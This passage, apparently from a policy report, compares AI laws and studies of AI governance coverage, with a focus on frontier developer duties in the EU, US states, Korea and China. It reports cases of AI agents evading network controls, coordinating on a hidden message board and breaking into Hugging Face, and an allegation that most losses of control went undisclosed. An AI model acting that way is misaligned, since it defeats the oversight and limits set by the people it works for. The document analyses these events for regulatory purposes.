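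The EU has since passed a law with roughly that aim. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider can break the law even if its system has another purpose, provided that such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. That describes Grok in December 2025 quite well. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just better enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. The ban does add to the DSA, because it also applies to small apps with no connection to a large platform.

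### Rules on transparency, manipulation and content

The table applies the four tests to rules on information control as of December 2026.

| Rules | Scope | Duty | Reach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: transparency duties | Partial: reveal that AI is involved, not who shaped the answer | Pass | Partial: include foreign companies serving the EU, but covert campaigns can ignore them | Pass on paper: fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
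| AI Act: ban on manipulation | Partial: harmful manipulation, but not omission or honest persuasion | Pass | Partial: same limits | Pass on paper: fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| DSA | Partial: includes risks to elections and public debate | Pass | Partial: only very large platforms and search engines | Partial: fines of up to 6% of turnover, but slow cases |
| China's content and labelling rules | Partial: foreign and private control, but not the state's | Pass | Partial: services offered to the public in mainland China | Pass: review before launch, then inspections |

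The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people that they are machines, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Older systems had until 2 December to add the marks. A label can help a voter recognise a fake video, but a chatbot that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist still complies with these duties if it tells users that it is a chatbot.

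Andrews notes in *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect* that the Act has banned manipulative techniques since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive methods that distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not cover a chatbot that persuades people with accurate facts, although offering facts was the most effective method in the British experiments. It might cover a campaign that relied on false claims, but a regulator would have to show that a change in political behaviour amounted to significant harm.

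The DSA comes closest to describing the danger. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections and public debate. But the companies write these assessments themselves, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law against child abuse images, which are the most clearly illegal content, it will struggle with disinformation. Slanted answers would be even harder to act against, because they are usually legal.

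China's 2023 rules require public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, much like the EU's.

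### When the rule is the danger

China's rules do as well as any in the table, yet they also require the censorship that Pan and Xu measured. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image. Between April and July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign during which companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive answers. Stricter enforcement of these rules leaves people knowing less. More coverage is therefore not always better when the risk is control over information, because the state writing the rules may be the one exercising that control.

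Democracies face a milder version of this problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developer of a European model filtered Russian-language training data by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as gay rights. It also cites the Latvian media regulator's existing restrictions on access to websites linked to Russian state media. The developer had good reasons and published them, but users of the model cannot see what the filter removed. A government could use a similar argument to have its own critics filtered out.

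Governments also disagree about which rules amount to censorship. American officials have often called the DSA censorship, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine under it (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The accusation is weak in this case because regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks as deceptive design, not to anyone's opinions. The EU had already accepted X's proposed remedies in July (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

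Disclosure rules are harder to abuse than content rules, since a government cannot easily hide criticism by making companies reveal more. A useful rule would require developers to publish which political topics they filter and whether a government told them to. It would apply equally to a Chinese developer that filters discussion of Tiananmen and a European one that filters Russian propaganda. The EU AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes do not require such disclosure.

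## How coverage has been measured

The tables on bias and information control test a handful of rules. Several researchers have tried to measure AI governance as a whole by scoring dozens of documents or comparing many countries. Their results mostly support premise 5, but the researchers define coverage differently, and some of the largest gaps they report depend on how they count.

### Twenty-one instruments and 29 risks

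Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments against 29 risks. The instruments include the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Franklin chose them for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI, and gave each one a score from 0 to 3 on every risk:

- 0: the instrument does not mention the risk.
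- 1: it mentions the risk, perhaps in a preamble, but has no working provisions on it.
- 2: it has specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices.
- 3: it backs specific provisions with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

The average of all 609 scores was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories, which gives 168 pairings of an instrument with a category. The instrument did not address the category in 58% of pairings and only mentioned it in 30%. It had provisions without enforcement in 10% and provisions with enforcement in 2% (three or four pairings). Almost all the top scores went to two EU laws, the AI Act and the DSA.

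Company frameworks did better than the AI Act on technical safety. OpenAI's framework scored 2.0 on security and conflict, and the table gives the other two companies' scores. Dashes mark scores that Franklin's post leaves out.

| Category of risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU AI Act | Average of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| Security and conflict | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
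| Governance and institutions | 1.3 | 1.0 | – | 0.85 |
| Human and societal | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.3 | 0.0 | – | 0.30 |

Franklin argues that companies write detailed rules on technical safety because safe products help them keep growing, and that they ignore problems they contribute to, such as job losses and market concentration. The scores fit the claim about technical safety. They are weaker evidence of self-interested neglect, because Anthropic's framework scores about as low on economic and social risks as the average instrument, so companies are not alone in neglecting economic risks. Both companies also score above average on governance and institutions, the category that includes the concentration of power in a few AI companies, though other risks in that category may explain their lead.

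Franklin also offers an explanation that fits better, which is that people who write rules tend to address risks they already have the tools to handle. AI developers already run safety tests, so a framework can require them. Dealing with mass unemployment would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together, which few governments have arranged for AI.

Eleven of the 29 risks scored close to zero on every instrument. They include monitoring models for deception and coordinating a response to an AI crisis. Franklin adds that no instrument deals coherently with agents that act in the world unsupervised, and that no standing body could organise a joint response if an AI system caused a disaster in several countries at once. Aviation, nuclear power and finance all have such arrangements.

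These two gaps matter a great deal for premise 2, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Agents did not fit any of the 29 risks, so the finding about them is Franklin's judgement, not a score. Crisis coordination appears both among the risks that scored near zero and among the topics that fit none of the 29, so it is unclear what Franklin scored. The claim about agents is also dated, since China issued guidance on them in May 2026.

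### What an average hides

Suppose ten instruments could address a risk. One is a strict law that scores 3, and the other nine don't mention the risk and score 0. The average is 0.3, the same as Franklin found for economic risks, even if the law binds everyone who could cause the harm. Publishing an eleventh document on an unrelated subject would lower the average further without making anyone less safe.

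Taking the best score for each risk would avoid this, but only if the best instrument applies to the right people. The rubric matches three of the four tests of coverage fairly well: a 1 roughly means that an instrument passes on scope, a 2 on duty (though Franklin also gives a 2 for mere recommendations) and a 3 on enforcement. Franklin did not score the fourth test, reach, so a law that binds only companies in a country with no AI developers could get full marks. For cross-border risks, this is the most serious flaw in the exercise.

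Franklin also gives all 29 risks equal weight, so the danger that people lose skills by relying on AI counts as much as the danger that a developer loses control of a model. If all 21 instruments scored 3 on the five deadliest risks and 0 on the other 24, the average would be 0.52. That is lower than the actual figure, although most people would probably consider such a world much safer.

The scores date from April 2026, before the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on AI models in August. It is hard to tell how much this power would change the scores, because Franklin scored texts and the Act's text already provided for fines. Some scores may now be too high, because Franklin gave the Act credit for requiring conformity assessments (checks that a high-risk system meets the rules before it goes on sale), and the EU has since postponed that requirement to December 2027 at the earliest.

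Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores and asked readers to challenge them. However, nobody seems to have published a second rating of the same 21 texts, and the longer working paper Franklin promised does not seem to have appeared. A score of 1 can be hard to tell from a score of 2, so a second scorer might have produced a noticeably different average.

The nearest thing to a check is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's much larger *MIT AI Governance Map*, in which a language model rated more than 1,000 documents, most of them American, on a similar three-point scale. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that collected the documents, describes how the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small trial for a project of this size, and the MIT team is still validating the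 ratings.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same project's ratings for 684 US federal documents. Most documents that mention a risk spend no more than a few sentences on it. Security and reliability get more attention than economic or environmental harm, and the documents rarely discuss what might happen when several agents interact. These results are close to Franklin's pattern, though they do not confirm any particular score. The documents include bills that Congress never passed, so the study measures what officials and legislators write about more than what anyone is required to do.

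### Legal force in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found a way around the problem with averages. They studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, none of which is home to a frontier developer by their definition. They read 101 instruments published by 30 July 2026 and recorded 382 provisions in four areas:

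- **Systemic risk assessment:** duties to look for dangers that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a serious incident.
- **Evaluation and verification:** tests of what a model does, and checks on whether claims about it are true.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** bans on particular uses, abilities or results, and ways to notice when someone breaks them.
- **Serious incident reporting:** duties to notify someone after serious harm.

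For each area, Schwab and colleagues recorded the strongest instrument that each jurisdiction has. Binding law in force ranks highest, followed by soft law such as official guidance, then national strategies, then bills and drafts. One such binding law is enough for the highest rank, even if the jurisdiction also has many vague documents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

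They found that only the EU has binding AI law covering all four areas across the whole economy. Brazil has a binding resolution that addresses all four, but it applies only to the courts' own use of AI. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Of the 382 provisions, 22% are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those.

The number of provisions was a poor guide to their force. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions and South Korea has 16, but Korea's AI law imposes a duty on companies that provide general-purpose models, while none of the United Kingdom's 12 binding provisions does. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU makes developers evaluate their models, but their detailed findings list a Korean article that does. Korea has therefore probably tried to require such evaluations too.

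The study comes closer than Franklin's to testing reach, because it records who bears each duty and at what stage. Fewer than one in three risk-assessment provisions apply before a model's release. Many duties fall on government bodies or on companies that use AI, which is understandable in countries that can't license or tax the developer. Eleven of the jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The others would have to persuade a developer or another regulator to deal with a dangerous model.

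Schwab and colleagues also looked for a body responsible for combining incident reports from several companies, and found none in any of the twenty. Each company reports only on its own system. The same gap would affect the rejected accountant in Nairobi.

Schwab and colleagues built their four areas partly from the AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU covers them so completely. They also left out the United States and China, so their "only the EU" finding applies only to the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

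Legal form can also understate the pressure companies feel. The study includes no binding law from Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank could lose its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance on AI. How widely this holds is unknown, because Schwab and colleagues held interviews about only three of the jurisdictions.

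### Twenty-four countries in five tiers

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report rates countries, including the United States and China, rather than documents. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event run partly by China's internet regulator. Two of the report's three leaders and most of its writers work in Beijing. Its contributors included staff of the Chinese AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax.

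The team examined how prepared 24 countries were in six respects:

- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, warning and response
- accountability, including for agents and open models
- international coordination and training

These break down into 22 indicators, and the indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law requires companies to report incidents. The team answered the questions from public documents available by 31 August 2026. It then placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. It treats S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". It did not add the tiers up or rank the countries.

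Countries were best prepared in institutions and organisation. About two-thirds reached the top two tiers for setting standards, and more than half did for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about a quarter reached them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. For agents, the figure was around a third, which is better than Franklin's account would suggest.

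An A can be easy to get, however. A country qualifies for one in laws and policies if it has a bill before its legislature and one of its regulators has opened a single investigation into an AI product. Schwab and colleagues would put the same bill on their lowest level. The reported proportion of countries with stable legal arrangements is therefore probably too high. If the criteria for incident reporting are equally lenient, the low figures in that category are more striking.

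The team also counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can raise three of the 24 results. It asks whether companies must register AI systems or get approval before launch, which suits China's approach, as Schwab and colleagues' four areas suit the EU's. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a US team might have chosen differently.

### Where the studies agree

| Study | What it rates | What the best result requires | How it treats reach | How it treats general law |
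|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | 21 texts, including company frameworks | Provisions backed by enforcement | Not scored | Mostly left out, but the DSA is in |
| Schwab and colleagues | Provisions in 20 jurisdictions | Binding law in force | Records who has the duty and when | Left out unless it targets harms from general-purpose AI |
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | Usually rules plus evidence of action | Some questions on foreign providers and cross-border enforcement | Left out, except when regulators use it against an AI product |

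All three studies found that governments and companies describe risks much more often than they enforce rules about them, and that arrangements for responding when something goes wrong are weak. Franklin found almost nothing on crisis coordination, half of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues examined have no duty of their own to report serious incidents, and few of the countries the World Internet Conference covered share warnings across borders. Because the three agree on this despite using different material and methods, it is the best-supported part of the claimed gap.

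Some of the differences between these assessments are only apparent. Technical safety is the best-covered area in Franklin's matrix and one of the weakest in the World Internet Conference's assessment. But in Franklin's matrix, company frameworks score highest on technical safety, while the conference assessed what whole countries had in place. A country can be poorly prepared to test AI models even though a company elsewhere has a detailed plan for testing its own.

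Japan's law to promote AI produces a similar mismatch. Schwab and colleagues classify Japan as having no binding law because the statute imposes no relevant duties on companies. The World Internet Conference counts promotion laws, so the same statute puts Japan at least in tier B for laws and policies. The two studies could therefore be cited for opposite claims about whether Japan regulates AI.

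### Does general law already cover AI?

The most important objection to these studies is that they leave out laws that do not mention AI but may still apply to it. Most laws do not name the technology they apply to. Computer-crime law forbids breaking into other people's systems, product-safety law requires goods to be safe, and negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If these laws apply to AI as they do to everything else, counting only AI documents will show gaps that do not exist.

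South Africa, for example, is the only jurisdiction for which Schwab and colleagues found nothing in any of their four areas. Yet its Consumer Protection Act of 2008 makes producers and importers liable for harm from defective goods, and defines goods to include software. A South African injured by a faulty AI product might therefore have a remedy, even though the table suggests the country has no rules.

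The American figures may mislead in the same way. Hung and colleagues found that finance and health care get less attention in federal AI documents than experts' concern about them would suggest. But both sectors are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and had strict rules long before they used AI. Officials may have written fewer AI documents about them because they saw less need. Hung and colleagues caution that general law may already provide protection.

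Courts and regulators also apply general law to AI companies. German courts did not need an AI statute to rule against xAI and Google over false statements, and Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT relied on data-protection law. The choice of which laws to count can be arbitrary. Franklin's matrix, for example, includes the DSA, which covers AI only when it is part of an online platform. If a platform law is counted, there seems to be little reason to leave out negligence law.

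General laws close more of the gap for some dangers than for others. They close the most for bias. The main American protection against a biased hiring program is the Civil Rights Act, which a study of AI laws would miss because it is decades older than the software. General laws do little about information control, because a chatbot that leaves out a government's crimes usually doesn't break any of them.

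Accidents are a mixed case, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. Computer-crime laws usually require someone to have intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI intended this one. Negligence does not require intent, but a victim can sue only after suffering harm and working out who caused it, and Hugging Face could not identify its attacker until OpenAI called. Neither kind of law would clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone in June that its agents were using a hidden message board.

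Schwab and colleagues describe a related weakness in countries that rely on existing regulators, where reporting rules still cover only the events they were written for. A bank may not have to report an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious payment, even if the same failure could be disastrous the next time.

General law therefore fills more of the gap after harm than before it. It gives many victims someone to sue, but seldom requires a developer to test a model before release or report a near miss. General law is enough to disprove the claim that no rules apply to dangerous AI, but it is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that few rules outside the EU require developers to prevent a catastrophe. The American and Chinese rules that Schwab and colleagues left out could still weaken that narrower claim.

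None of these studies, whichever laws they include, can show whether the rules work. Schwab and colleagues recorded what instruments require, not whether companies file reports or authorities act on them. Franklin gave OpenAI's framework a 2.0 on security and conflict in April 2026, three months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that a text can score high while supervision is poor, though one failure does not show that the framework is useless.

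Comparing the number of accidents under strong and weak rules can mislead, because a country that makes companies report incidents will appear to have more of them. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, a period when governments were passing more AI laws. The rise could mean that the laws are failing, that more people use AI, or that journalists pay closer attention. It would be more informative to track a single duty over time, such as the EU's requirement to report serious incidents, by counting the reports and checking whether any of them leads a developer to change its model.

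## What laws and company commitments require of frontier developers

Four laws impose duties specifically on the companies that train the most capable models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's chapter on models with systemic risk on 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its most demanding duties for another year. These laws are the main legal answer to premise 2, because many of their duties apply before anyone is hurt.

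The New York and Illinois laws share long passages with California's SB 53, which AGORA's online archive of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025). The EU's AI Act states the duties briefly, and a separate document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), explains how a company can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

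### How much computation makes a frontier model

All four laws use training computation to help decide which models count. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model processes. Active parameters are the ones it uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

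Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, and this model uses about seven times that amount. The state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶, and the model reaches only 72% of that. Later training also counts toward the state threshold, so another 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning would bring the model up to it.

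A company can argue that a model above the EU's threshold poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

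On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their computation were usually too high. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027. If the projection relies on similar public estimates, the real number could be much lower.

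The statutes exempt models below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from nearly all their requirements. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started training one model above the threshold, as Anthropic apparently has, but most of the duties apply only to the models above it. For a Claude model below the threshold, SB 53 requires no safety framework, no risk summary at release and no incident reports, though it says developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents. California's whistleblower protection still applies, because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. Illinois limits this protection to models above the threshold, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

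European law does cover the same models. The European Commission explains that the Act covers any model among the most advanced of its time, and that the computation threshold is a way of finding them. In the three states, by contrast, companies with equally dangerous models can have different legal duties because one used less computation to train its model. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so little is lost for now, but a company in the same position could lawfully choose not to.

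### Assessing the risk

The most direct requirement is in Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which makes providers evaluate their models and reduce the systemic risks they find. The evaluations must use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The code also requires signatories to work through a full risk-management process before major deployment decisions, which CSET judged went far beyond what companies were already doing. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Every signatory has to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Because manipulation is on the list, frontier law addresses premise 4 to a small extent, although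 a chatbot's silence about a massacre would probably not count as harmful manipulation.

None of the state laws requires a developer to run any particular test. A large developer must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does next, then publish a summary of its assessments when it releases the model. The company therefore chooses the tests and the pass mark. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* slightly tightens the wording of California's SB 53, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic rather than how it "approaches" it. That might help a regulator reject a vague answer, but the law still sets no maximum level of risk.

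### Publishing a safety framework

The state laws apply this duty to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must cover ten topics, including outside testing, incident response and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Illinois requires reports at release starting in 2027 and a framework starting in 2028. Smaller frontier developers must publish little more than a release date, a list of languages and the model's intended uses.

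Publication matters because all three states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into something close to a legal duty. This also makes specific promises riskier than vague ones, since a company that pledges to stop training at a defined level of danger could be fined for continuing, while one that pledges to "consider appropriate measures" is unlikely to be.

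In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that its wording was ambiguous. Whichever reading was right, OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself. If a regulator had written the rule, it could at least have clarified it.

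Signatories to the EU's code of practice send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they need to publish only high-level summaries, and only where this helps to reduce risk, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act). Officials therefore get more information under the EU's system than under American state law, while outside researchers depend more on the state laws for these documents.

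### Securing the model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Article 55 requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The state laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders, and allow penalties for developers that don't follow their own descriptions.

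The rules for reporting a stolen model differ sharply. Signatories to the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, New York and Illinois, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights becomes a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If criminals copied a model but had not yet used it, its developer might not have to tell any of the three states. This is hard to defend, because a warning about a stolen hacking model is most useful to hospitals and power companies before the thieves use it.

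### Reporting incidents

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | Becomes aware of the model's involvement | Discovers the incident | Determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | Has reason to believe that one occurred |
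| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

The EU's reporting deadlines come from the code, although BCLP attributes them to the Act itself. The two-day deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists a 15-day deadline for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for violations of fundamental rights. A severe case of discrimination could therefore be reportable in the EU, whereas none of the state laws covers such a case.

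What triggers a report matters more than the states' deadlines. All three states use the same four-part definition of a "critical safety incident". Three parts require harm: death or injury after someone gains access to the weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of the model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

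The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet this definition. Nobody was injured, so only the deception part could apply. OpenAI's agents evaded its network controls, but the company could argue that the agents had not deceived it, or that a hacking test was designed to provoke such behaviour. The law would also apply only if one of the models exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

A broader reporting trigger could have required a report before the attack began. If the alert on 27 June, which led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, had triggered a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June, more than a week before the attack began. But the message board had not caused any injuries, and none of the state laws would clearly have required a report about it, even if all of them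 had been in force.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to report near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, or to treat an incident as more urgent because the harm would be irreversible. Near misses happen often enough to matter. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

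California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. If that is right, a voluntary system can leave out most incidents. The state is suing under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In an August report, published before the suit, OpenAI promised better isolation and monitoring. The company also said that the July incident had not affected customer data or its products, according to Xinhua. Neither statement explains why the other incidents went undisclosed. However, the omissions do not prove that OpenAI violated a reporting rule, because most of the incidents may have been too minor for any existing law to cover.

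A duty to report near misses could overwhelm officials with trivial cases, and engineers might avoid writing things down. Aviation deals with the second problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. The EU has moved a little in that direction. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's view that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice.

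The public may learn little from the reports that companies do file. All three states exempt these reports from public-records laws and will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality is reasonable for details that would help an attacker. But there are so few frontier developers that readers will either be able to identify the companies easily or find the summaries too vague to be useful.

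### Outside checks and penalties

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

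The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, such as having a framework and following it, and examines its internal controls, but nobody has to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants. Europe's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of large platforms, yet X's risk assessments left out Grok three years in a row.

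Even so, an auditor with full access could have helped OpenAI by connecting warnings that separate teams had seen. Finding enough competent auditors by 2028 may be hard, since even METR's team relied on AI agents to read OpenAI's evidence.

The Commission can also demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require a developer to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under Article 93 of the Act, it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers do not need a licence to release a model, so the Commission would have to act quickly on the report it receives before release, or act afterwards.

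The EU AI Act also allows much larger fines than the state laws. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's original bill set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, while $3 million would be about 80 minutes of revenue.

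These state penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions from investors but less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents, but the sections on civil penalties do not cover it. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it is not a licence based on the model's safety. Operating without one carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

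### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of their most powerful models, to have a system for handling accidents, and to report the results to the science ministry. The government set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ operations and added further conditions, so they would not apply to the Claude models below that figure either. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

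Unlike any American state, China controls the launch of public chatbots. It requires a security assessment before launch, regardless of how much computation the developer used. However, the national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks that mostly concern content, such as challenges to socialist values, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A model could pass without anyone testing whether it would escape its developer's control. China's general rules on network security help a little, because they require many operators to report significant incidents within four hours, including some far too small to count as catastrophes under California law. But these rules are not designed for a model that misbehaves without causing an outage or a data breach.

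### Washington and the states

The United States has no federal law that imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

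In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflicted with national policy, challenge them in court and withhold some federal money from the states concerned. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* mentions broadband funding as one means of pressure. The order made exceptions for laws on child safety, data centres and state purchasing, but not for frontier safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

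It did not stop states from passing their own laws, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. In May 2026, the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. The White House had sent Congress its recommendations for a national law in March, but the three state laws were still on the books in December.

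A second order, in June 2026, created a voluntary programme for powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified capability tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days before a wider release. Testing capability avoids the problem with computation thresholds, and a month is long enough to find some serious flaws. But companies can decline to take part, and outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are because they are classified.

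The state laws provide for eventual federal rules by letting a developer meet its incident-reporting duties under a federal rule that the state accepts as at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Congress could still override all three state laws, even with a weaker law. They are therefore a less secure basis for regulation than the EU's AI Act, even though they apply where most frontier developers are based.

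### What the companies promise

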